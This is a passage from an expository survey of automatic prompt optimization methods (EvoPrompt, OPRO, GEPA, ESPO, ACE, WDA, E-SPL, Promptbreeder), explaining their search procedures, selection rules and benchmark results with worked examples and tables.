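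The following step is hypothetical, but Yang and colleagues measured its scores with PaLM 2-L on the GSM8K test problems. EvoPrompt would use development questions instead. Suppose the population has only two prompts, "Let's think step by step" and "Let's solve the problem together". The optimizer might cross them into "Let's solve this problem together step by step", then mutate this into "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". Asked a second time, it might cross them into "Let's work on this problem step by step" and add "Take a deep breath" at the front. The harness tests the two final versions and ranks them with their parents.

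| Prompt | Role | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | Second child | 80.2% | Survives |
| Let's think step by step. | Parent | 71.8% | Survives |
| Let's solve the problem together. | Parent | 60.5% | Discarded |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | First child | 49.4% | Discarded |

The first child prompt is a fluent blend of its parents but scores well below both, so the effects of a prompt's traits aren't simply additive.

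How parents are drawn matters less than the ranking. With the two scores above, the better parent would have only a 54% chance of being drawn over the other. Guo and colleagues compared this rule with choosing parents entirely at random. Averaged over two tasks, the rule scored 48.17 and random choice scored 47.50.

EvoPrompt's other version imitates differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. That algorithm takes the difference between two solutions $b$ and $c$, scales it by a factor $F$, and adds it to a third solution $a$:

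$$y = a + F(b - c).$$

It then mixes $y$ with a fourth solution, the base, to make a child. The optimizer cannot subtract one sentence from another, so it lists where two prompts differ. The two parents above share only "Let's". The optimizer rewrites only the differing phrases, combines them with the best prompt in the population, and mixes the result with the base prompt. The child replaces the base prompt if it scores higher.

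Guo and colleagues reasoned that wording shared by surviving prompts is probably useful and should stay. This was supported by a test of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where accuracy was 75.6% when the optimizer changed only the parts that differed between prompts and 69.9% when it could change everything.

GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts in these experiments, and either GPT-3.5 or Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answered the questions.

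| Method | Seven classification tasks, Alpaca-7B | BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| APE | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| EvoPrompt, genetic | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| EvoPrompt, differential | 77.1% | 75.0% |

The standard prompt was a human-written instruction for each classification task and "Let's think step by step" for BIG-Bench Hard. Only the second column provides much evidence about reasoning, since the classification tasks mostly involve sorting reviews, news items and questions into categories. Its results are also less certain, because they come from a single run and the harness chose each prompt by its score on 50 questions, with a standard error of about six points.

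In one comparison, Guo and colleagues ran the iterative form of APE and the genetic version of EvoPrompt for nine rounds on rating movie reviews on a five-point scale, with each method using about 5.4 million tokens. APE scored 45.8% and EvoPrompt 50.2%, so combining parent prompts seems to improve on rewording the best prompt, at least in this one run.

### When the prompts become too similar

Selection removes variety. Suppose one prompt in a population of ten is clearly the best, and it and each of its descendants produce one equally good child per generation. The family grows from one to two, four and eight prompts, and fills the population in the fourth generation. After that, crossing two prompts only combines versions of the same sentence, and the search will probably never find a better approach that starts from a different idea. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this premature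 convergence.

Yang and colleagues describe the same process in OPRO. After a much better instruction enters the list, the optimizer writes similar ones, which replace the older ones. The average score jumps a few steps later, when the list contains mostly good instructions, but the optimizer then has fewer kinds of instruction to learn from.

Random restarts introduce new prompts, either by beginning the search again or by adding a few prompts without parents to each generation, as Mind Evolution does with its plans. The new prompts need not be especially good. On the movie-review task, EvoPrompt's genetic version reached 49.3% from ten randomly chosen prompts and 49.6% from the ten best available. Only starting from the ten worst lowered the score noticeably, to 47.8%.

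A similarity filter rejects a new prompt that is too close to one already in the population. Usually, as in Promptbreeder, the harness converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between the lists. A strict filter may throw away the version that works, because prompts with nearly the same meaning can score very differently, as the table of parents and children shows.

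An archive keeps prompts that a simple ranking would discard. It might hold the best prompt of each length or style, so that long prompts are compared only with other long ones. Guo and colleagues suggested that later work try algorithms with such archives. GEPA, a method from 2025, can similarly keep a prompt that does best on some questions even if its average score is lower.

Differential evolution slows the loss of variety because each new prompt competes only with its base prompt, so the descendants of one successful prompt cannot fill the whole population at once. Its prompts varied more in length than those of the genetic version and gained more new words in later rounds. It also scored higher when started from the ten worst prompts, but only by 0.8 points.

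### What later methods kept and dropped

Later methods have kept the loop of proposing, testing and selecting prompts, but rely less on blind variation. EvoPrompt gives its optimizer two prompts but not the mistakes the task model made with them. ReflectivePrompt (Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2025) adds short-term and long-term written reflection to the evolutionary loop, so that new prompts can draw on what earlier rounds revealed.

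Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, kept almost the whole genetic algorithm but used it to find a text from which an image generator will reproduce a given picture. To vary the starting population, they ask a model for several descriptions that each open with a different visual element. During crossover, the model also sees the picture and, where two parents disagree, checks which is right. Their comparison with a baseline bears on the doubt raised in APE about repeated rounds. The baseline wrote all 60 of its candidate prompts at once, while PromptEvolver wrote the same number over several generations and, they report, consistently did better. Most reasoning tasks, though, give the optimizer nothing like the picture to compare a prompt's wording with.

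A newer objection, made in *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is that evolutionary optimizers tend to add rules and caveats in every round, until the prompt is long and repetitive. A new rule may fix an error and raise the score, whereas deleting a useless rule usually leaves the score unchanged, so selection doesn't favor the deletion. In one of OPRO's runs with text-bison, the prompt grew from one short sentence at step 2 to five sentences at step 29. One of the five, which says that the writer "may or may not use" diagrams, probably didn't help. But growth isn't inevitable, since the best OPRO prompt for PaLM 2-L had ten words.

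Liu and colleagues mainly criticize GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on records of failed attempts. They say it uses only a few errors per round, makes only one kind of change, and chooses the best prompt using too few questions. ESPO starts by collecting all the errors on 70 training problems and having a model sort them into three to seven patterns. The model then writes new prompts in four ways: addressing the causes of the errors, merging rules without adding length, softening or removing harmful rules, and adding facts from the examples. ESPO then combines and refines the prompts over two rounds.

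The harness chooses among about ten finalist prompts by drawing 20 random samples, with replacement, from 30 validation questions. It selects the prompt that wins the most samples and breaks ties in favor of the shorter prompt.

ESPO averaged 74.67% on seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 70.91% for GEPA, and its prompts were 47% shorter (1,004 characters against 1,878). All methods started from deliberately bad instructions, such as to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets or to refuse to answer in a privacy task. Liu and colleagues chose this setup because optimizers that start from good prompts usually finish within one or two points of each other. The gap therefore measures how well each method recovers from a bad start, and it may be much smaller with a sensible starting prompt. ESPO's lead also varied by benchmark. It led by 8.8 points on HoVer, which tests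 whether a model can check claims against several documents, but the two methods tied on GSM8K and were nearly level on two other benchmarks.

When Liu and colleagues limited the length of GEPA's prompts, the prompts shrank by 38% but average accuracy barely changed, from 70.91% to 71.00%, so shorter prompts were not the reason for the higher accuracy. Most of the extra text added tokens and time to every question but did little harm to the answers. On HotpotQA, however, the limit lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 39.8%, so some of the accumulated rules were useful.

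It is less clear which part of ESPO is responsible for the improvement. On the tweet task, Liu and colleagues added ESPO's four ways of writing prompts, but not its more careful selection, to GEPA, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. They take this as evidence that variety hurts when selection is unreliable, which is plausible, but the drop is only six tweets out of 500. ESPO without the repeated sampling also scored 70.6% in one of their comparisons and 73.8% in another, although the configuration appears to be the same in both.

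ESPO's largest gain was on GSM8K, where Qwen3 32B, an open model, scored 15.0% with the starting prompt, 35.4% after GEPA and 91.4% after ESPO. Liu and colleagues trace this gain to a mismatch between the format of the model's answers and the format the test expected, so the model could presumably do most of the arithmetic from the start.

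## Rewriting instructions from records of failure

A low score shows that a prompt is bad but not what to change. The trace of a failed attempt is often more helpful, but EvoPrompt's optimizer isn't given it. For example, if a model has to combine facts from two documents and its second search query only rewords the first, the prompt probably needs an instruction to search for what is still missing. Since 2023, researchers have built optimizers that read such traces, write a reflection on what went wrong and edit the prompt accordingly.

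### Textual gradients

ProTeGi (2023) was an early method of this kind. A model reads a small batch of problems that the task model got wrong and writes a criticism of the prompt. The optimizer then edits the prompt to address this criticism, which is called a textual gradient. After each round, the harness keeps the best few prompts and continues from all of them, a procedure called beam search.

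TextGrad extended the idea to systems that call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and once to answer from the results. Because a bad query can cause a wrong answer, TextGrad passes criticism of the answer back to the earlier steps, much as ordinary training passes error signals back through the layers of a neural network.

Vassilyev and colleagues argue that editing a prompt can now achieve more than it could when these methods appeared. Early optimizers searched for wording that would draw out what a model had already learned, but current models follow instructions well enough that an edit can give them a new strategy.

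### One round of GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined reflection with evolutionary search in GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method for improving systems that contain one or more prompts. Their system for HotpotQA, for instance, had separate prompts for writing search queries, summarizing documents and answering the question. They used 150 questions to learn from, 300 validation questions to compare candidates, and another 300 held-out questions for the final test.

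At the start of each round, the harness runs one version of the system on three randomly chosen learning problems and records the traces. One run on one problem is called a rollout. The evaluator returns a score and written feedback. On HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found, and on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it lists which requirements the answer met and which it missed.

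The harness then picks one of the system's prompts, rotating through them. A model reads that prompt with the traces, scores and feedback, and writes a replacement. It is told to include any strategy that would work more generally and any specialized facts about the task, because the task model may not have those facts later.

Next, the harness runs the edited system on the same three problems and discards the edit if the average score has not improved. Otherwise, it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best validation average.

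The three-problem test saves a lot of computation. On HotpotQA, rejecting an edit takes six rollouts and accepting one takes 306, so the 6,871 rollouts of the main experiment allow only about 20 accepted edits. The test is also crude, because an edit that changed nothing would still pass about a third of the time if every answer were a coin toss. GEPA uses most of its rollouts on the validation set, which is meant to catch edits that pass by luck.

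One HotpotQA prompt began as a single line that told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. The evolved version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second query should look for what is missing. In its example, the summary contains the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". This is much more specific than "Take a deep breath", and it is hard to see how random rewording would have produced it.

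### Keeping prompts that do well on a few problems

GEPA uses scores on individual problems to choose the starting prompt for each round. In this made-up example, three prompts have each attempted four validation problems, and 1 stands for a correct answer.

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average | Can be a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | Yes |
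| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | Yes |

B has the second-best average, but A dominates it because A solves every problem that B solves and one more. C has the worst average, but it is the only prompt that solves problem 4, so no other prompt dominates it. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto front, here A and C.

GEPA draws the next parent from the front with probability

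$$P(\text{choose } k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where $f_k$ is the number of problems on which prompt $k$ has the best score or ties for it. A leads on three problems and C on one, so GEPA picks A three quarters of the time and C one quarter. An optimizer that always revised the best average would never return to C. By revising C, GEPA might get a prompt that still solves problem 4 and also solves some of the others.

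Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, keeping the rest of the method the same. The average score rose from 48.8% to 54.9% when the optimizer always revised the best version, to 54.0% with a beam of four versions, and to 61.3% with Pareto selection. When the optimizer always revised the best version, it found a clear improvement early, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. Evolutionary prompt search also suffers from this premature convergence.

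An optional step called merge combines two versions on the front that share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, and have changed different prompts. If one version has an improved query-writing prompt and the other has an improved summarizing prompt, the merged version takes both. Where both versions have changed the same prompt, it takes the one from the higher-scoring version. Unlike EvoPrompt's crossover, merge copies whole prompts instead of blending their sentences.

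Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9% to 52.4%, mostly because of a ten-point fall on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they merged too early with Qwen3 8B, before the lines of prompts contained different lessons.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The comparison that drew the most attention was with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. It learns only from the scores. Agrawal and colleagues gave it 24,000 rollouts per task.

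They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimizer that does not diagnose failures. MIPROv2 drafts 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each prompt in the system, then uses a statistical model to search for the best combination. GEPA's budget was within about 10% of MIPROv2's. The table shows the held-out results with Qwen3 8B, without merging.

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's total rollouts |
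|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 43.3% | 55.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3% | 38.7% | 47.3% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 46.6% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing a user's private details.

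GEPA's six-point lead over GRPO comes mainly from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both, the written feedback lists the documents the system failed to find, information that GRPO's scores do not include. On the two mathematics tests, where the feedback has no such list, GRPO won by six points on AIME and GEPA led by less than one question on LiveBench. A model can evidently learn how to search from a prompt, but these results do not show that prompting can replace training for mathematical reasoning.

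The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt, not the rest of the search. Over the whole search, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. Neither method achieved much on IFBench. On a test of 294 questions, GRPO finished a point below the starting score and GEPA less than two points above it.

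GRPO may be able to do better than it did here. It gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, and others often run it for several times as long. Agrawal and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. When they trained all the weights on a simpler version of the HoVer system, GEPA's lead was similar.

The comparison with TextGrad is more informative about GEPA's search, because both methods use written feedback. On GPT-4.1 mini, the average score rose from 53.0% to 58.7% with MIPROv2, 59.1% with TextGrad and 65.2% with GEPA, under similar budgets. GEPA still had slightly more feedback to use, because TextGrad could not use feedback addressed to individual prompts. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contain several worked examples.

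The learned instructions also worked on another model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B, it averaged 62.0%, nine points above its starting score and only three below its score with prompts evolved for it directly. But APE's arithmetic phrase had lost its benefit when moved from InstructGPT to PaLM 2-L. A rule about which document to look for is probably less specific to one model than a phrase whose effect depends on its exact wording.

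Evolved prompts can also store knowledge that a model lacks. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for a new type of AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of compiler feedback, its programs averaged 4.25% for how well they used the chip's vector units. GEPA's feedback added passages from technical manuals that matched the compiler's error messages. A single evolved prompt then raised the score to 26.85% without access to the manuals. Without GEPA, looking up the manuals for each program gave 16.33%. But GEPA evolved the prompt on the same programs used to score it, so the result does not show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

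Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. It found one that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

Independent tests of GEPA have been less favorable. Vassilyev and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, where agents complete multi-step tasks by writing code. In three of four comparisons, the evolved prompt did worse than the starting prompt, once by nine points. They used GEPA's lightest search setting, and agents with the starting prompt already solved 64% to 82% of the tasks. GEPA did improve on the starting prompt in all four comparisons on two other benchmarks.

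### Playbooks and lost lessons

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time. This is risky for an agent that meets new tasks every day, because a rewrite made in response to today's failure can drop a lesson from last month. Playbooks are designed for this situation.

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of useful strategies that the model consults and updates as it works through problems. When a model has to rewrite such a memory in full at each update, it tends to summarize, and a long list of specific lessons can shrink to a few general remarks. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a system from 2025, addresses this problem, which its paper calls context collapse.

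ACE avoids this problem by never rewriting the whole list. One role attempts the task, another reflects on the result, and a third, the curator, turns the reflection into small changes to individual entries. ACE also records how often each entry has helped or harmed, which makes bad lessons easier to find, and removes near-duplicates by comparing the meanings of entries.

ReasoningBank, also from 2025, stores each lesson as a short item with a title, a description and the advice. It draws lessons from both successful and failed attempts, and gives the agent only the few items that seem relevant to the current task. The memory can therefore grow without making every prompt longer, but a lesson can't help if the search doesn't retrieve it.

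Of the three, Vassilyev and colleagues included only ACE in their controlled tests, in a slightly simplified version. They ran it on AppWorld, on the web research benchmark BrowseComp+, and on RewardBench2, where the model picks the best of several responses. The agents were two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the reflections and edits. After 30 rounds, ACE improved on the starting playbook in seven of eight comparisons, by 3 to 9 points.

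In the eighth, GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 67.2% to 62.7%. Vassilyev and colleagues attribute the drop to an excess of step-by-step procedures in the playbook. Such procedures suit an agent that has to write code but can interfere with making a single judgment.

### The same problems as ordinary training

ACE's basic loop takes one failure, writes one reflection and makes one edit. Vassilyev and colleagues argue that this loop has the same difficulties as training a network's weights, and that the standard remedies have equivalents in text.

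One difficulty is noise. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a batch of examples so that no single odd example determines the step. Similarly, the editor can be shown several diagnoses at once and told to look for what they have in common. Results also vary within a task, as the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Comparing a success with a failure on the same task makes it easier to find the decision that mattered.

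Rewriting instructions can also cause forgetting. An edit to a playbook can overwrite a lesson that still worked, just as a network trained on new data can lose old skills. The remedy in both cases is to keep returning to old examples. Vassilyev and colleagues store failed tasks and retest the agent on them until it passes several times in a row. They also remove tasks that the agent keeps failing, so that these don't use up the budget.

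Edits can also swing back and forth if the editor has no record of why it made the last one. Training algorithms counter this with momentum, a running average of past steps. Vassilyev and colleagues use a log for the same purpose, recording what changed, why, and how well it worked. The editor receives the log but the reflecting model does not, so that past conclusions do not bias its analysis of new failures.

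They added six remedies to ACE one at a time. The table gives the change in the average score over the eight comparisons.

| Difficulty | Remedy | Change from ACE |
|---|---|---|
| One odd failure drives the edit | Use up to three failures per edit | +0.9 |
| Luck affects a single attempt | Repeat each task and compare successes with failures | +3.3 |
| The score doesn't show which lesson was at fault | Run the task again and have the agent cite the lessons it uses | −0.7 |
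| Reflections merely retell the trace | Require the type of failure, its cause and the missing lesson | +3.5 |
| New edits undo old lessons | Test again on earlier failures | +0.8 |
| Edits swing back and forth | Keep a log of changes and reasons | +2.7 |
| All of these | All six remedies together | +3.2 |

Changes of less than a point are too small to mean much on tests of this size. Two of the three remedies that clearly helped require no extra attempts at the tasks, only a more careful reading of the traces and a record of past edits. Using all six remedies was no better on average than asking only for a structured diagnosis.

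The remedies also interact. On BrowseComp+, adding tests on earlier failures to ACE lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score by 2.7 points. Yet when Vassilyev and colleagues removed those tests from the full set of six remedies, the score fell by 18 points, to well below that of the starting playbook. The effect of a combination is therefore hard to predict from trying each remedy alone.

Like training, rewriting prompts can lead to a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. ACE and its extensions revise a single playbook, so they have no alternative to continue from if revisions stop improving it. GEPA addresses this by keeping a Pareto front of candidates, but it has to score many more of them.

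### What the failures add

When a playbook written from an agent's failures raises the agent's score, the gain may come from the information in those failures or from selection alone. An optimizer that proposes lessons and keeps the best ones could improve an agent without reading a trace. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026) aims to separate these two sources of improvement.

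Mitra and Saluja's agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning turned off. A larger model, the teacher, wrote lessons for it in the form "WHEN situation THEN action". In one condition, the teacher read records of the agent's attempts. In the other, a fixed sentence replaced the records, but the procedure, the budget limits and the scores for its proposals were the same. They registered the main comparisons and the rules for judging them before they saw the data.

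They first tested the lessons on 2,997 generated decisions from customer service in online retail. Each conversation stops where the agent must choose its next action, such as changing an address or asking a question. The agent got 70.3% right without lessons, 76.8% with lessons written without seeing the records, and 80.9% with lessons written from the records. Reading the failures added 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.7). About 60% of the total gain came from lessons written without seeing the records.

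In both conditions, the teacher's task description stated the rules the agent was supposed to follow. The entire gain from blind search came from the one task whose rule the description spelled out. The experiment therefore measures how well a teacher can phrase a known rule for a small model, and provides little evidence about whether failures help a teacher discover an unknown rule. Failures might matter more when the rule is unknown, since a blind teacher would have nothing to start from.

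The improvement did not carry over to complete conversations. On 114 retail tasks with four attempts each, the agent succeeded 82.9% of the time without lessons and 81.6% with the lessons written from failures. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3, so a small benefit is possible. The lessons did change the agent's behavior. It changed a customer's items before the address in six conversations without the lessons and in none with them. But such mistakes were too rare, or affected the outcome too little, for avoiding them to raise the success rate.

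Results on tool use were weaker still. On BFCL, a benchmark in which the agent completes requests by calling functions, Mitra and Saluja screened lessons on 60 problems before trying them on 240 new ones. None of the eight lessons written from failures passed the screen. The one lesson that passed came from a teacher that had read only the documentation, and it said to check the current directory when the agent did not know it. The estimated gain was 4.9 points on the screening problems, but the score fell by 0.3 points on the new ones.

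A note with no advice did better. The agent read only that it could call functions and should handle each request as needed, and it scored 4.5 points higher than with no note. Mitra and Saluja treat this result as exploratory. If it holds up, part of the benefit of some playbooks may come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content.

The BFCL benchmark turned out to be unreliable. Two model-based reviewers without access to the agent's answers judged 146 of the 240 test problems defective, mostly because the scorer would reject a correct response. This weakens every conclusion from BFCL, including the negative ones. The retail results do not depend on BFCL, and together they suggest that lessons from failures help most when the test resembles the situation where the failures occurred.

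### Evolving the steps of self-criticism

Self-Refine uses the same kind of criticism for every task. Zhou and Cheng instead use failures to learn what each round should check and how many rounds there should be. Their method, WDA (Workflow-Designing Agents), starts by giving the model a single prompt to solve the problem, then adds more prompts to form a chain. Each later step receives the question and the previous step's output, and can revise that output.

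WDA changes the chain with three operations. Replace rewrites one prompt after a reflection on three examples. Add uses a reflection to write a new step at the end. Split divides a prompt that has grown too long into two consecutive steps with different duties, such as working out a question's requirements and then writing the answer. Split and ESPO both address the accumulation of rules, but Split spreads the rules over several steps, while ESPO merges and removes them.

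WDA selects chains in a similar way to GEPA. Rewritten and added prompts must improve the score on three examples, and the new chain's scores on a larger set then determine whether it joins the Pareto front. Split proposals skip the three-example test. At the end, WDA goes back through the best chain's ancestors and drops any final changes that brought no gain.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, average of five benchmarks | GPT-4.1 mini, average of five benchmarks |
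|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| Self-Refine | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| GEPA | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| WDA without Split | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| WDA | 51.2% | 49.0% |

The finished chains called Qwen3.5-9B twice per question and GPT-4.1 mini three times, whereas Self-Refine could make up to seven calls. For Qwen3.5-9B, the advantage over Self-Refine therefore did not come from more computation when answering, which supports the idea that criticism works better when the model is told which mistakes to look for. The comparison with GEPA is harder to interpret because GEPA optimized a single prompt and so had only one call per question. Zhou and Cheng also did not give the searches equal budgets, and they present the results as descriptive rather than as a ranking.

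### Changing prompts and weights together

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning can Facilitate Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tried combining prompt evolution with reinforcement learning, a possibility raised by GEPA's results. Their method, E-SPL, trains the model instead of keeping it frozen, but still evolves the prompts through reflection on the model's attempts.

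In each training round, the model attempts the same problems under several system prompts. Let $r_{i,j}$ be the reward for its $j$-th answer under prompt $s_i$, and $V_i$ the average reward under that prompt. With $M$ prompts and $N$ answers per prompt, the weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (r_{i,j} - V_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid s_i, x).$$

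Each answer is compared only with others written under the same prompt, so a gain that comes from the prompt alone is not attributed to the weights.

E-SPL also uses the same attempts to compare the prompts, so it needs no separate validation runs. Raw scores from different rounds are not comparable because both the problems and the weights change between rounds. E-SPL therefore uses only the ranking within each round, which it feeds into TrueSkill, a rating system for players in competitive games. A fixed copy of the original model then reads the attempts made with the round's best prompt, writes down the mistakes and edits the prompt to create a child prompt. The child starts with its parent's rating but with more uncertainty, and E-SPL soon tries it because selection favors uncertain prompts.

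| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Web search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 48.6% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 6.6% |
| Prompt evolution only | 57.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.3% | 50.0% | 38.8% | 44.2% |
| Both (E-SPL) | 60.6% | 52.7% | 45.1% | 48.6% |

DeepSeek v3.1 took the first three tests, which are mathematics competitions or problems written in their style. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered the search questions. For BeyondAIME, the training problems were easier than the test problems.

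The combination did best on all four. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that prompts hold knowledge that can be put into words, while weights hold skills that cannot. Two examples fit this explanation but do not prove it. One evolved search prompt told the model to trust a result only if the exact phrase appeared on a reputable site. On a BeyondAIME problem, the model first settled on 2, then cited a learned rule about checking small cases, found its mistake and reached the correct answer, 432.

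The search test has only 64 questions, so the lead over reinforcement learning alone is about three questions. For each mathematics test, the table shows the better of two versions of E-SPL, with or without an optional crossover step. Crossover raised the HMMT score from 51.6% to 52.7% but lowered the BeyondAIME score from 45.1% to 42.5%. The weaker version still beat reinforcement learning alone on both tests.

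Some of the learned rules were wrong. One presented a lower bound on a quantity as its exact value, and another only vaguely outlined an algorithm that needs a precise matching step to work. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person can read and correct such a rule, but not a change in weights. The person must know enough mathematics to notice the error, however, and these rules had survived because they were often useful.

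Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model in training should edit its own prompts. The fixed copy of the original model did slightly better as the editor, by 1.7 points on HMMT and 0.9 on BeyondAIME. They suggest that edits are less stable when the editor keeps changing. But they expect a fixed editor to become a bottleneck eventually, because it does not improve along with the model it writes for.

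## Evolving the instructions that write other instructions

In APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and GEPA, the optimizer follows instructions that are written by people and stay the same throughout the search. If these instructions lead to poor edits, selection can discard the edits but can't change the instructions. Since 2023, several systems have also searched over the optimizer's instructions. They have to judge these instructions indirectly, by what the optimizer writes with them.

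### Promptbreeder's two levels

Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, gives each task prompt $P$ a companion called a mutation prompt, $M$, which tells the model how to change $P$. The model reads the two joined together and writes a new task prompt:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P).$$

The same model can also rewrite the mutation prompt. For this it reads a hyper-mutation prompt, $H$, joined to $M$:

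$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M).$$

A typical mutation prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." $H$ is always the same sentence: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

Each evolving unit usually contains two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model reads the first task prompt with the question and writes out its reasoning, then reads that reasoning with the second task prompt and gives the answer. In one version, the unit also includes solutions that led to correct answers, which serve as worked examples.

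To make the starting population of 50 units, the harness joins a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", to a description of the problem. For GSM8K, that description is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The model's continuation of this text becomes a task prompt.

### One tournament and its cost

Promptbreeder selects units through contests between pairs. In this made-up example, simplified to one task prompt per unit, the harness draws two units and tests each on 100 random problems. The first unit's task prompt is "Draw a diagram representing the math problem", and it gets 58 right. The second unit's task prompt is the problem description itself, and its mutation prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt". It gets 66 right, so it wins and stays unchanged. The harness then replaces the loser with a modified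 copy of the winner.

The harness randomly draws an operator that determines the change. With the simplest operator, the model reads $M + P$ and might write "Find the answer to this number story and give it in digits". With hyper-mutation, the model reads $H + M$ and might write "Restate the prompt so that its goal is clearer". It then applies this new mutation prompt to the task prompt, and the child keeps both new prompts.

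The harness never tests the new mutation prompt directly. It copies the mutation prompt only if the task prompt in the same unit wins a later tournament, because it copies the whole unit. A good mutation prompt can therefore disappear if it happens to produce one weak task prompt, and a useless one can spread if another operator produced the winning task prompt in its unit.

The small batches also add noise. A prompt with a true accuracy of 77% beats one with 80% about three times in ten. Testing every prompt on the same small set would reduce the noise, but Fernando and colleagues thought that prompts selected this way might do worse on new problems.

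In each generation, the harness pairs off all 50 units and scores each one on 100 questions, with two calls per question. That takes

$$50 \times 100 \times 2 = 10{,}000$$

calls, or 200,000 to 300,000 over the usual 20 to 30 generations. Writing the new prompts adds fewer than a hundred calls per generation. A run of 20 generations read about 301 million tokens, roughly 1,500 per call, and took an estimated 12 hours. EvoPrompt's classification runs needed only about 20,100 calls.

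### The operators

Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes. Their descriptions list ten, probably because crossover follows another operator instead of replacing it.

| Class | Operator | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order | The model reads the problem description and starts a list of 100 hints. The first hint becomes the task prompt. |
| | First-order | The model rewrites the task prompt as the mutation prompt directs. |
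| Estimation of distribution | Unranked list | The model reads the population's task prompts in random order and continues the list. |
| | Ranked list | The model continues a list that runs from worst to best. |
| | Lineage | The model continues a list of the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population. |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | The model writes a new mutation prompt from the problem description and a thinking style. |
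| | First-order | The model rewrites the mutation prompt under $H$. |
| Lamarckian mutation | Working to prompt | The model reads a correct solution and infers the instruction behind it. |
| Crossover and shuffling | Crossover | With a 10% chance, the harness swaps in a task prompt from another unit, favoring high scorers. |
| | Context shuffling | The harness replaces some of the unit's worked examples with other correct solutions. |

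The Lamarckian operator turns the result of using a prompt into a new prompt, so it is named after the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. It resembles APE's method of inferring an instruction from examples.

Promptbreeder puts the best prompts at the end of the ranked list, because the model tended to imitate the last entries, but deliberately tells the model that the order is descending. This contradiction made the new prompts more varied. The unranked list omits scores because, in early trials, the model seemed unable to interpret them and copied existing entries. A similarity filter removes near-duplicates from both lists.

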